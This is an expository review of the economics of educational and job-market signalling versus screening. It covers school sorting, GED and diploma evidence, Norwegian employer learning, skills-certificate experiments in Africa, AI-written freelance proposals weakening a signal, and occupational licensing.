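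Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* reports that pass-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep the exact test results confidential. This fits the theory that a profit-maximising monopolist certifier reveals little, but it is weak evidence for it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that a certifier who wants to inform the public might also use broad grades, because more sellers of middling quality then apply.

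Certifiers that reveal little do further harm if the people they certify can improve. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri 2001), sellers choose the quality of their goods. A certifier gives them a reason to choose higher quality, which makes the market more efficient, but quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. Similarly, if a school teaches something useful, giving everyone a certificate would weaken students' reason to learn.

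### Schools that choose their students

Schools can also compete through admissions. *Anti-Lemons* (2012), by Bentley MacLeod and Miguel Urquiola, examines schools that build their reputations by selecting good students. In this setting, good students gather in the same schools, and competition between schools can improve what students learn, but not always.

Competition might fail to reduce the waste if employers know which school a worker attended but nothing else about her. In the sorting case, suppose one school admits everyone and raises each student's output by 10, so its graduates produce 80 on average. Another school teaches nothing but can identify able applicants and admits only them. An able student would produce 110 after the first school but earn only the average of 80. She would earn 100 after the second, so she chooses that one. When all the able students do the same, average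 output falls from 80 to 76.

The loss in this example arises because students choose a school partly for the other students it admits, not because anyone wastes effort on signalling. More informative grades would help, since able students would stay at the better school if it could show employers that they produce 110. In the model of Camboni and colleagues, by contrast, informative grades lead students to waste effort.

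Milton Friedman argued in 1955 that letting parents choose schools would improve education. In *Is Education Consumption or Investment*, MacLeod and Urquiola (2018) reviewed the evidence and found little support for this. Their review counts against assuming that competition between schools makes education more productive. Because it concerns learning, it doesn't test whether competition makes students spend more effort on signalling.

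## Can wages show whether a credential is sorting or screening?

Employers pay more for a credential whether it sorts workers or screens them, and they would also pay more if schooling simply taught useful skills. Spence's comparison of models showed that the same wages can result from sorting or from learning that raises output from 50 to 100. Screening can also produce these wages if a less able worker would do damage worth 50 in the job that requires the credential, but anyone can produce 50 in another job. In all three versions of the running example, the credential takes an effort of 50, which costs an able worker 25.

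| | Sorting | Screening | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay with the credential | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay without it | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Surplus per head with the credential | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Surplus per head if the credential disappeared | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Without the credential, employers in the sorting version would still hire everyone. In the screening version, hiring everyone would yield less than 50 per head, so all workers would take the other job. A researcher with perfect records of pay and schooling could not tell whether abolishing the credential would add or subtract 10 per head.

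The gap in pay measures the private return, which is what one person gains by holding the credential. Between able and less able workers it equals

θ_H − max{θ_L, u}

where u is what a worker produces elsewhere. As with the effort needed to signal, the amount of damage makes no difference to the premium once θ_L is below u.

### What would tell the cases apart

Wages provide some evidence about θ_L if people without the credential do the same job for less money. Employers presumably get work worth at least that wage from them, so θ_L is positive, unless they do harm that falls on customers or colleagues and that the employer doesn't pay for. In the screening case, people without the credential don't get the job at all, but their absence doesn't prove that they would do harm, because a minimum wage or a fixed pay scale can also lead employers to turn productive people away.

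Changes in output are more informative. If the credential disappeared, output before subtracting the cost of effort would stay at 70 per head in the sorting version and fall from 70 to 50 in the screening version. But it would fall by the same amount in the learning version, so a researcher would also need to know whether the credential changes what people can do.

Credentials can also raise output when they teach nothing and every worker is productive. Wolpin (1975), in *Education and Screening*, modelled firms that hire at random, so that some end up with more skill than others. If extra skill adds less and less to a firm's output, this unevenness lowers total output, and credentials help firms avoid it. Suppose two firms hire two workers each from a group of four, two with a skill of 100 and two with a skill of 50. If a firm's output is ten times the square root of its workers' combined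 skill, total output is about 241 when one firm gets both of the more skilled workers and 245 when each firm gets one.

The most direct evidence would come from hiring mistakes. An employer who pays 100 to a less able worker loses 50 in the sorting version and 150 in the screening version. Accident reports or records of spoiled goods might show this difference, but payroll records would not. Experiments that give employers new information can at least show who gets hired. The wage premium for an occupational licence is as ambiguous as the premium for a degree.

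### Tests from the 1970s

An early test did look at who gets into which job. Taubman and Wales (1974), in *Education on a Screening Device*, used "screening" for a particular kind of exclusion, in which a lack of education keeps someone out of an occupation where he would have produced or earned more. They looked for it in three steps:

1. For each occupation, they estimated how earnings depended on education, mental ability and other characteristics.
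2. They used these estimates to predict what each person could earn in every occupation, and assumed that people would choose the one that paid best.
3. They compared the predicted share of people in each occupation with the actual share. If fewer people with little education held well-paid jobs than predicted, but the prediction was right for the well educated, something other than choice was keeping the first group out.

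Taubman and Wales attributed part of the earnings gap between education levels to such barriers. By their definition, the barriers keep out people who would have done the job well, whereas in the screening case of Camboni and colleagues, the people kept out would have done damage. The test cannot easily distinguish the two cases, because it predicts what excluded people would have earned from the earnings of similar people who got in. Employers may have hired those who got in for talents that the data don't record. The recorded characteristics explained less than 30% of the variation in earnings in every occupation.

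Taubman and Wales also explained why employers might not just try people out. In a firm with a division of labour, they wrote, one error "might cripple a whole production line". The risk of such errors is a reason to think θ_L is negative in some jobs, but they did not measure it.

Other researchers added ability scores to their wage equations and found that the premium for schooling hardly changed. Wolpin pointed out that this result does not prove that schooling teaches skills, although many concluded that it does. If employers cannot see an applicant's ability and judge her by her schooling instead, her pay depends on her schooling even if the researcher knows her ability exactly.

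Weiss extended this argument to studies that had seemed to avoid the problem. Some compared identical twins with different amounts of schooling and found that the premium might be as large as in the whole population. Others found that people forced by law to stay at school longer because of their date of birth gained as much as those who had stayed by choice. One would expect both results if schooling taught useful skills, but also if employers judged each applicant by her schooling and did not ask about her twin or her date of birth.

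The evidence on what pupils learn fits less well with the view that schooling raises pay only through learning. Weiss cited work by Joseph Altonji on Americans who finished high school in 1972. Estimates usually put the value of a year of schooling at 7% to 10% of earnings. But among people with the same number of years at school, those who had taken more courses earned no more, even 13 years after leaving. Weiss concluded that measurable learning in secondary school explains at most a quarter of the extra pay from finishing high school. He attributed much of the rest to perseverance, which makes graduates less likely to quit their jobs.

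That explanation leaves the sign of θ_L open, because someone who soon quits is harmful only if training her costs more than she produces.

### People close to a pass mark

To separate a credential's effect from those of ability and learning, researchers look for people with the same skills, only some of whom hold the credential. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, found such people among American high-school dropouts. The GED (General Educational Development) is a set of five tests that lead to a substitute for a high-school diploma. In 1990 the states set different pass marks, so a candidate with an average score of 46 and a lowest score of 37 would have passed in Arizona but failed in Florida.

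Tyler and colleagues had test results for about 80,000 candidates aged 16 to 21 and their average earnings five years later. White candidates with scores like these earned $9,628 a year in states where they had passed and $7,849 in New York and Florida, where they had failed. Candidates who would have passed anywhere also earned $305 more in the first group of states, so part of the gap came from differences between the states. Subtracting that $305 leaves about $1,470, a gain of roughly 19%. Two other comparisons between groups of states gave gains of $1,531 and $907. The $907 figure is probably an underestimate because some of those who failed passed later.

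For candidates from ethnic minorities, the estimates ranged from a loss of $1,357 to a gain of about $230, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that many young minority men earned the GED in prison. In Florida in 1995, about 17% did, compared with 4% of young white men.

The design could exaggerate the gain if able candidates in lenient states did only enough work to pass. When Tyler and colleagues tried to correct for this, their most pessimistic assumption cut the gain in the first comparison to $612 and the gains in the other two by only 10% and 3%. All the corrected figures are imprecise. *Modeling the signaling value of the GED* (Lofstrom and Tyler, 2008) compared Texas dropouts who passed before the state raised its pass mark in 1997 with others who had the same scores and failed afterwards. It found no gain from the credential, perhaps because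 Texas had set such a low standard for so long. This casts further doubt on the earlier estimate of $1,531, because Texas was one of the four lenient states behind it.

The earnings are annual averages that include people with no recorded earnings. Even if the 19% gain is real, it could mean that employers paid GED holders 19% more, which would fit sorting, or that 19% more of them had work at the same pay, which would fit screening. The people who failed still earned nearly $8,000 on average, so many of them were productive in some job, but we don't know whether they would have been productive in the jobs open to GED holders.

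Ordinary high-school diplomas seem to matter less. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared the earnings of people who barely passed the final exam that some states require for a diploma with the earnings of people who barely failed it. They reasoned that the diploma itself cannot make anyone more productive, so any difference in earnings would be due to signalling. They found little evidence of a difference.

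This result is evidence against both sorting and screening by the diploma itself. It doesn't rule out signalling by years of schooling, which the two groups had in common. An employer who already knows that an applicant stayed in school to the end may learn little from whether she passed the last test.

Comparing people just above and just below a pass mark can measure what employers infer from a credential, because the two groups are equally able on average. For the same reason, the comparison cannot measure what would happen if employers hired the people they are trying to avoid, however large the sample.

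### When employers find out

A signal loses value as employers learn how productive their workers are. Many studies of employer learning therefore treat a wage premium that fades over a career as evidence of signalling, and one that lasts as evidence that schooling taught something useful.

That reasoning works in the sorting case but can fail in the screening case, because employers learn only about the people they hire. Suppose chance decides whether a worker gets the credential, as when she scores just above or just below the pass mark. The table shows how much the credential adds to her pay in the sorting and screening versions of the example, before and after employers have seen their workers perform.

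| | Sorting, at first | Sorting, later | Screening, at first | Screening, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able worker | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Less able worker | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A less able worker with the credential earns 100 until her employer finds out. Her pay then falls to 50, in the same job in the sorting version and in the other job in the screening version. An able worker who fails to get the credential in the sorting version starts at 50, and her pay rises to 100 once she shows that she produces that much. In the screening version she goes to the other job, where everyone produces 50, so nobody discovers what she could have done. Her loss is permanent, so under the usual test it would be attributed to learning, even though the credential taught nothing.

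The gains that Tyler and colleagues found did not fade. In their first comparison, GED holders earned less than the comparison group for the first two years, and the gain of about $1,470 appeared only by the fifth year. This pattern fits a credential that leads to jobs with training or promotion better than one that merely raises starting pay, but less able workers wouldn't necessarily do harm in those jobs.

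*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2021) uses employer learning to estimate the private and social returns to schooling. The social return here is the effect of schooling on the recipient's own productivity, excluding any effect on others. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1960 and 1975, with municipalities making the change at different times. The reform kept some boys at school longer for reasons that had nothing to do with their ability.

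What the reform did to their pay depends on whether employers knew about it:

- If employers don't know that the law made someone stay at school, they take the extra schooling as a sign of ability. The rise in his pay then includes both what he learned and what they infer, which together make up the private return.
- If employers do know, they draw no conclusion about his ability. His pay rises only by what the schooling added to his output.

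Aryal and colleagues assumed that employers knew when the reform had reached the largest municipality in their area, but not when it had reached the many small ones around it. Their data covered 718,237 men born between 1950 and 1980. For men from the small municipalities, an extra year of schooling raised earnings by 19.8% at the start of their careers, but the effect fell quickly towards 5.5%. For men from the largest municipalities, the effect averaged 8.8% and showed no clear trend.

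In their model, the private return after t years of work is the productivity effect plus a share of what employers initially infer from schooling. That share is

(1 − κ)/(1 + (t − 1)κ)

where κ is the speed of learning, between 0 and 1. It starts at 1 and falls as employers see more of a worker's output. With their estimate of 0.505 for κ, it is 16.4% after five years. The initial inference was worth 19.8 − 5.5 = 14.3 percentage points, so by then the private return is down to about 5.5 + 0.164 × 14.3 = 7.8%. Over a whole career, Aryal and colleagues put the private return at 7.9% a year and the social return at 5.5%, which makes signalling about 30% of the private return.

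Aryal and colleagues infer the 30% for signalling mainly from how fast the return to schooling fell in the small municipalities. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that employers there did not know about the reform and that their learning caused the fall. The model also allows schooling to be more productive in some places than in others. Simply subtracting one group's results from the other's would give a negative figure, because the productivity effect in the large municipalities was 8.8%, more than the whole private return elsewhere. Separately, an extra year of schooling raised the men's scores on a military IQ test by a quarter of a standard deviation, which supports the view that schooling taught them something.

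The Norwegian estimates cannot show whether θ_L is positive or negative. Aryal and colleagues' social return would omit the benefit of keeping harmful workers out, because a credential that does this raises total output without making its holder more productive. Their model also uses the logarithm of each worker's output, which is defined only when output is positive, so it assumes that no workers are harmful. Finally, they dropped years in which a man earned less than a threshold worth about $10,650 in 2015, to avoid confusing pay with hours of work. This removes many of the people whom employers did not want.

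A signal can be valuable even when employers learn quickly. Suppose employers discover half the difference between able and less able workers within a year and never discover the rest. A less able worker with the credential would then earn 75 instead of 50 for the rest of her career.

### Dividing up the premium

Surveys of this evidence have reached opposite conclusions. Fabian Lange and Robert Topel found little support for signalling in 2006, while Bryan Caplan suggested in 2018 that it accounts for 80% of the return to education. In *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025) quote both and offer a new way to divide the premium.

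Pay jumps when people complete a degree. In a 1987 study that Weiss cites, finishing the third year of college lowered wages by 4.9%, while finishing the fourth raised them by 17.6%. Few people would argue that students learn nothing in the third year and a great deal in the fourth. Kejriwal and colleagues start from this pattern, treating the extra pay for completing a degree as signalling and the extra pay for years of study as learning. To remove the effect of ability, they followed the same Americans over time and estimated their unmeasured skills from changes in their pay and schooling, allowing the market value of those skills to vary.

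They found that 47% of the apparent return to schooling came from differences in ability, 39% from signalling by diplomas and 14% from learning. Leaving ability aside, signalling made up about 74% of the return, compared with 30% in Norway. Nearly all of the signalling return came from college degrees. High-school diplomas contributed very little, which agrees with Clark and Martorell.

The gap between 74% and 30% arises partly because the studies cover different schooling, since the Norwegian reform affected boys who might otherwise have left after seven years. It also reflects how the researchers define signalling. Kejriwal and colleagues count some learning as signalling if the people who complete a degree are those who learned most from it, and some signalling as learning if employers also draw conclusions from years of study, as they seem to have done in Norway. Their results depend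 on people who worked before finishing their last degree, and they had no natural experiment in which chance decided who got one.

Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argues that no study of this kind can settle how much of the return to schooling comes from skills and how much from signals. He accepts that the evidence rules out both extremes, in which schooling does nothing but teach or nothing but signal. To measure the mix, a researcher would have to trace everything that schooling changes about a person and assign each change to one explanation or the other, but many changes belong to both. For example, when a Colombian university cut the course requirements of an economics and business programme, its graduates earned less early in their careers. The missing courses may have taught useful skills, but leading employers also gave applicants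 written tests on that material, so graduates might have lost out even if the knowledge was useless at work.

Huntington-Klein also objects that ability and employers' beliefs are too vaguely defined to measure, and that results from one setting cannot be combined with those from another. The last objection seems right about the Norwegian estimate, which applies to two extra years of compulsory school but not to a master's degree. Still, "unresolvable" is too strong a word for a single reform. If employers really were unaware of the reform, the fall in the return over a career measures how much they had inferred from schooling.

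Even if we knew exactly how much of the wage premium came from learning and how much from signalling, we would not know the sign of θ_L. Signalling accounts for the entire premium of 50 in both versions of the running example, but less able workers would produce 50 in the job in the sorting version and destroy 50 in the screening version.

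## What happens to hiring when a signal is added or taken away?

Unlike wage records, an experiment can show what employers would do if they knew more or less about applicants. Researchers change the information and record whom employers hire. In a laboratory, they also set how productive each type of worker is and what the signal costs, so they know whether the signal wastes resources or keeps harmful workers out.

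In *Job-market signaling and screening*, Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008) had 126 people at a London university play a version of Spence's game for money. In each round, a worker was equally likely to be able, producing 50, or less able, producing 10. The worker could buy education, which cost an able worker 9 and a less able worker 45. Two or three employers competed on wages without seeing the worker's type. The players took turns as workers and employers over 48 rounds.

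This is the sorting case, so education can only lower surplus. If nobody buys it, everyone earns the average output of 30. In the separating equilibrium, able workers buy education and keep 41 after paying for it, while the others earn 10. This spending wastes an average of 4.5 per worker. Able workers gain from separating, so all the tests discussed earlier select this equilibrium.

In half of the sessions, employers posted one wage for educated workers and another for uneducated ones before workers chose whether to buy education. Stiglitz and Weiss would call this version screening, although none of the workers are harmful. The last column of the table is the share of workers who bought education multiplied by what it cost them.

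| | Able workers who bought education | Less able workers who bought it | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating equilibrium | 100% | 0% | 4.5 |
| Worker moves first, two employers | 60% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Worker moves first, three employers | 72% | 11% | 5.7 |
| Employers move first, two employers | 68% | 14% | 6.2 |
| Employers move first, three employers | 49% | 7% | 3.8 |

In three of the four versions, players wasted more than full separation would have cost, yet did not fully separate. Almost half of the waste came from the small number of less able workers who bought education, because each of them paid 45. In two of the versions, less able workers had stopped buying education by the final rounds.

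Employers were slow to reward education. In the first rounds, the extra pay for it did not cover even an able worker's cost of 9, but many able workers bought it anyway. By the end, the premium had risen to between 16 and 21, about half of the 40 that the theory predicts. Most able players signalled in three of the four versions of this game, where they stood to gain from separating. Schmidt and Buell's players mostly pooled, but in their game separating would have hurt both types.

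### Certificates for people looking for work

In the laboratory, employers could use information only to set pay. In a real labour market it can also affect who gets a job and which one. Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2022), in *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills*, tested the communication, numeracy, grit and other general skills of 6,891 young Black South Africans who were unemployed or underemployed. Most had little work experience and few contacts who could recommend them. Chance then decided what each person received:

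- One group got a public certificate, with their results, name and identity number and the logos of the World Bank and a well-known job agency.
- Another group got a private certificate with the same results but no name or logos, so employers had little reason to trust it.
- A control group got no certificate and did not learn their results.

Three to four months later, about 30% of the control group had jobs, and the employment rate was 5 percentage points higher among people with public certificates. Their weekly earnings were 34% higher and their hourly wages 20% higher. Private certificates changed people's beliefs about their own skills, and the jobs they looked for, about as much as public ones did, but they had no effect on employment and raised earnings by less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from what employers learned.

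Carranza and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the gains were larger for people without work experience or a university education, who had few other ways to show what they could do. They also found suggestive evidence that the certificates helped employers more in judging which job suited a person than in judging who was the better worker overall. This resembles Stiglitz's example of the typist and the plumber, in which information raises output even though no worker would do harm.

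Bassi and Nansamba (2021), in *Screening and Signalling Non-Cognitive Skills*, arranged job interviews in Uganda between young workers and small firms. In some interviews, both sides saw a certificate of the worker's non-cognitive skills, which employers find hard to judge. The study covered 787 workers and 422 firms, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Disclosing Soft Skills Certificates at Recruitment on Labor Market*. The certificates made matching more assortative and raised earnings among workers who had jobs. An earlier version, Bassi and Nansamba (2017), *Information Frictions in the Labor Market*, reported that workers in the middle of the skill distribution gained the most employment. It estimated the scheme's internal rate of return at 9% to 29%.

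A study in Ethiopia compared two kinds of help for young jobseekers, a workshop on showing their skills to employers and a subsidy for travelling to look for work. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymity or Distance?*, found that helping people signal their skills brought large and lasting improvements. An earlier working paper with the same title (Abebe et al., 2017) reported that both kinds of help made people more likely to find stable, formal jobs. Neither significantly raised the overall employment rate, though employment and earnings rose among the most disadvantaged. A workshop may also teach people to apply for jobs better, so this experiment isolates the value of information less cleanly than the South African one.

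Carranza and colleagues cite evidence from Amanda Pallais (2014) and others that revealing references from past employers can also improve workers' prospects. People looking for a first job don't have these references, but they can still take a skills test.

### Did somebody else lose the job?

The experiments show that information helps the people who receive it. Whether it helps society depends on what happened to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and half of them get certificates. Afterwards, 35% of those with certificates have jobs and 30% of those without. Three different histories could produce this result:

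- The certificates led employers to fill jobs that would have stayed empty. Without them, 30% of everyone would have found work, so employment has risen by 25 people.
- The number of jobs was fixed at 325. Without the certificates, 32.5% of each group would have found work, so the certified gained 12 or 13 jobs at the expense of the uncertified and employment has not changed.
- The certified took 25 jobs from people outside the study. Total employment has not changed here either, but the people who lost out do not appear in the data.

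Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 5 points in each case. A researcher could tell the cases apart by certifying different proportions of jobseekers in separate towns and comparing total employment.

Carranza and colleagues answered real job advertisements with several real CVs and varied how many included a certificate. When only one did, that applicant was 11% more likely to get an interview than applicants without certificates. The advantage disappeared as more applicants for the same job had certificates. We would expect this if each employer had a fixed number of interviews to offer and the first certificate mainly put its holder ahead of other applicants. But if every applicant had a certificate, employers might still choose better among them, and we couldn't tell from interview rates.

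Displacement can change total output as well as who gets the job. Suppose a certificate leads an employer with one vacancy to hire an able worker instead of a less able one. If the displaced worker has no other work, output rises by 50 in the sorting version of the running example and by 150 in the screening version. If the displaced worker had been just as able, output would not change. To measure the social gain, a researcher would therefore need to know how many workers were displaced and how productive they and their replacements were.

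None of these results settles whether adding a signal improves hiring overall or mainly changes who gets the jobs. Carranza and colleagues did not directly observe whether other workers lost jobs, though they argue that most of their findings fit mechanisms that could raise total employment. In Ethiopia, the early results look more like a change in who got the good jobs than a rise in the number of people working. The Ugandan study has the most direct evidence of better matching, but its earnings result covers only people who found work, and certificates may have changed who found work.

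In the South African case, the average person with a public certificate earned extra income in the first three months equal to 2.3 times the cost of testing and certifying one more person. The scheme would therefore have covered that cost within three months even if others had lost 56 cents for each extra dollar the certified earned.

### A free test and a costly signal

Even if a certificate clearly raised total output, that would not show that signalling is worthwhile, because people did not have to study for months to stand out on these tests. The experiments measure the value of the information but leave out the effort people usually make to convey it.

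A signal can raise surplus if it is free but lower it if it is costly. In the screening version of the example with 60% able workers, costly signalling lowers surplus from 40 to 30 per head, while a free and accurate test would raise it to 60. An experiment with free certificates in this market would therefore show a gain of 20 per head, even though a costly signal that conveys the same information causes a loss of 10.

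Judging a costly signal requires comparing a market that has it with the same market without it, and counting the effort spent on the signal. Applications for freelance work offer a rare chance to do this, because language models have recently made a once costly signal take almost no effort.

### When cover letters became cheap

On Freelancer.com, employers advertise short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal much like a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250 and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the platform added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

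Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on an advertisement and her application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. To measure the signal, they had a language model mark each proposal on nine criteria. Five assessed whether the applicant had read and understood the advertisement, and these counted double. The other four assessed general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero on the first five.

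Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as signals should in Spence's theory. A given worker's proposals were better tailored to the job when she spent longer on the application. Employers preferred tailored proposals, and raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. Hired workers who had spent longer on the application were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. The tailoring score also predicted good ratings, but controlling for effort reduced that link by 41%.

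By 2024, this pattern no longer held. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer to write scored lower. A high score no longer predicted a good rating. Employers now valued a score one standard deviation higher only about as much as a $15 price cut, even though scores varied more than before.

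### Estimating ability from effort

Language models may also have changed the jobs on offer and how well people did them, so these comparisons do not show how losing the signal alone affected the market. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without the signal.

In the model, a worker chooses a price b and an effort e. Her chance of getting the job is P(b, e), and c is the lowest payment for which she would do it. Effort costs her e²/(2A), where A is higher for more able workers. She chooses b and e to maximise

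P(b, e) × (b − c) − e²/(2A)

Two conditions hold at her best choice:

- b − c = P/|∂P/∂b|, because asking for another dollar must gain her as much when she gets the job as it costs her in lost chances.
- e/A = (∂P/∂e) × (b − c), because another minute of effort must cost as much as it brings in.

The data show how employers respond to prices and effort, so the first condition gives c and the second gives A. If a worker has a 5% chance of getting a job and each extra dollar on her price lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, her margin b − c must be $50. If another minute of effort raises her chance by one percentage point, that minute is worth 50 cents. In this situation, a worker who stops after four minutes must find effort half as costly as one who stops after two, so her A is twice as high.

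Galdin and Silbert then calculated the average ability behind each score, which is what employers would infer from it. They estimated that employers would pay about $52 for one additional standard deviation of ability. A worker's country, her reputation on the platform and how soon she responded explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little besides the score to judge ability by.

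This method takes Spence's critical assumption for granted, because the model defines ability as finding effort easy. The ratings support the assumption, but a worker might also find it easy to write a good proposal because she is keen on that job. The model cannot distinguish such enthusiasm from skill.

### The market without the signal

In the simulation, proposals take no effort to write and employers learn nothing from them, so workers compete on price, reputation and other visible characteristics. The table compares this simulated market with the market before ChatGPT.

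| | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning price | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, so employers are about as well off as before. Total surplus falls only slightly, partly because workers no longer spend time on proposals. Able workers also tend to need higher pay to take a job, presumably because they have better alternatives, so society gives up less when a less able worker does the job.

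The costly signal made the market about 1% better off than it would have been with no signal, after subtracting the cost of the effort. The calculation accounts for displacement by including the applicants who lose out on a job as well as the one who gets it.

The 1% gain is much less certain than the change in who gets hired, because modest errors in the model's assumptions could turn a gain that small into a loss. The model implies that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired, probably because it leaves out the value of building a reputation. It also assumes that employers learn nothing about ability from a worker's price.

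The result also doesn't carry over to credentials that take much longer to earn. Each job had about 29 applicants, who spent a minute and a half each on their proposals, so all the proposals for a job took less than 45 minutes to write. A degree takes years, so it would have to improve hiring far more for its value as a signal to justify that time.

In the model, the ability of the least able fifth of workers is worth about −$39, but the zero point is arbitrary, so the minus sign doesn't show that they would do harm, as the screening case requires. The signal could raise surplus here even if every applicant were productive, because each job goes to only one person and the signal affects who gets it.

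### What happened on the platform

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye 2025, revised November 2026) examines the same platform around the launch of its writing tool. It covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023 and uses a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between a proposal and the advertisement. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it.

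After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with getting an offer disappeared. Employers discounted proposals written with the tool by 70% and those written without it by about 36%, so people who still wrote their own proposals lost part of the benefit of doing so. Experienced employers reacted more strongly than inexperienced ones. Employers also gave more weight to reputation when choosing whom to contact, which Cui and colleagues warn could favour established workers over newcomers.

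They found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in the prices that workers asked and received. Prices fall by 5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the simulation removes the signal entirely, whereas in 2023 the signal had lost only part of its value. A fall of 1.5% in the share of jobs filled would also be hard to detect by comparing the months before and after the launch. The more important prediction is that employers would hire less able people. Completion rates are a crude test of that, since a less able worker may finish the job but do it less well.

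Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using these models placed more value on good letters written by hand. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that giving applicants access to these tools can either increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes.

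A writing tool can make cover letters more or less informative to employers, depending on which applicants it helps most. If it reduced the effort of tailoring by the same proportion for everyone, able workers could simply do more of it, as they would if an exam became easier. But a letter can only be tailored so far, and the tool on Freelancer.com helped weak writers most. Workers whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation better tailored than average gained about half as much from access to it. If a tool helped able applicants more than others, employers could learn more from cover letters than before.

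## Does occupational licensing keep harmful workers out?

It is illegal to work in a licensed occupation without a licence, whereas someone without a degree or skills certificate can still look for an employer willing to hire her. Governments justify licensing as a way to protect the public from incompetent or dishonest workers, so it is the closest real-world counterpart to the screening case. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) report in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* that about one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds a licence.

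Licensing requirements often bear little relation to the danger of the job. An American can qualify to drive a tractor-trailer by passing a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, but in most states needs at least 1,500 hours of training to become a cosmetologist. According to FREOPP's *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth in America*, barbers in some states must train longer than emergency medical technicians.

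### Harm that employers don't pay for

In the screening case, employers turn harmful workers away because hiring them would lose money. But an employer can profit from a worker who does more harm than good if other people bear the harm. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of a building site, where an accident may injure passers-by. The worker's value to the employer is then higher than her value to society, which is the θ_L that matters for total surplus.

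Suppose a less able worker earns her employer 50, as in the sorting case, but does 100 in damage to strangers. Her total contribution is −50, as in the screening case. Employers ignore the damage, so they hire everyone.

| | Output for employers | Damage to strangers | Cost of effort | Surplus per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody signals | 70 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Able workers signal voluntarily | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
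| The law requires a licence | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A voluntary signal makes things worse here. Employers learn who the less able workers are, cut their pay to 50 and keep employing them, so the damage continues and the effort is wasted. Licensing makes it illegal to employ them. The effort needed to deter them is 100, as in the screening case, and licensing is again worth the effort only if fewer than half of the workers are able.

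If customers bear the harm themselves, they have a reason to avoid bad workers or pay them less, so the market may need less regulation. It can still fail if customers cannot tell good workers from bad, or if they underestimate the danger, as when a homeowner hires a handyman for a job that needs an electrician.

### Minimum quality standards

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland analysed licensing as a remedy for Akerlof's problem, in which buyers pay only for average quality, so the best sellers leave. A hypothetical market with three equally large groups of workers shows how a minimum standard can help. The best workers produce 100 for their customers, the middle group 60 and the worst 20. In another occupation, the best could earn 70 and everyone else 30. Customers cannot judge quality, so they pay every worker the average.

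| | No standard | Minimum of 60 | Minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the job | middling and worst | best and middling | best only |
| Pay | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Combined output of one worker from each group, in either occupation | 150 | 190 | 160 |

Without a standard, the average would be 60 if everybody stayed, which is too low to keep the best workers. A minimum of 60 excludes the worst workers and brings the best back. Leland found that such standards don't generally achieve the first-best outcome but do raise welfare in some cases. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the model, one such case is a market where quality costs little to provide.

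The best workers would each gain another 20 from a minimum of 100, but combined output would fall by 30. If these workers controlled the licensing board, they would choose that minimum. Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. A high standard also leaves fewer people competing for customers, which can push prices up further. Kleiner and Soltas point out that when new rules exempt people already in the occupation, those people can support a stricter standard without having to meet it.

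Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. But he showed that several of Leland's other conclusions depend on better workers having better alternatives. If better workers have worse alternatives instead, low pay drives away the worst workers first. Because this screens out some bad workers without licensing, quality is not always too low and licensing is not always desirable.

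American medicine may be an example of the restriction Leland warned about. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. Between 1980 and 2025, the population over 64 grew by 140%, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures show that supply is tight, but not how good the rejected applicants would have been as doctors.

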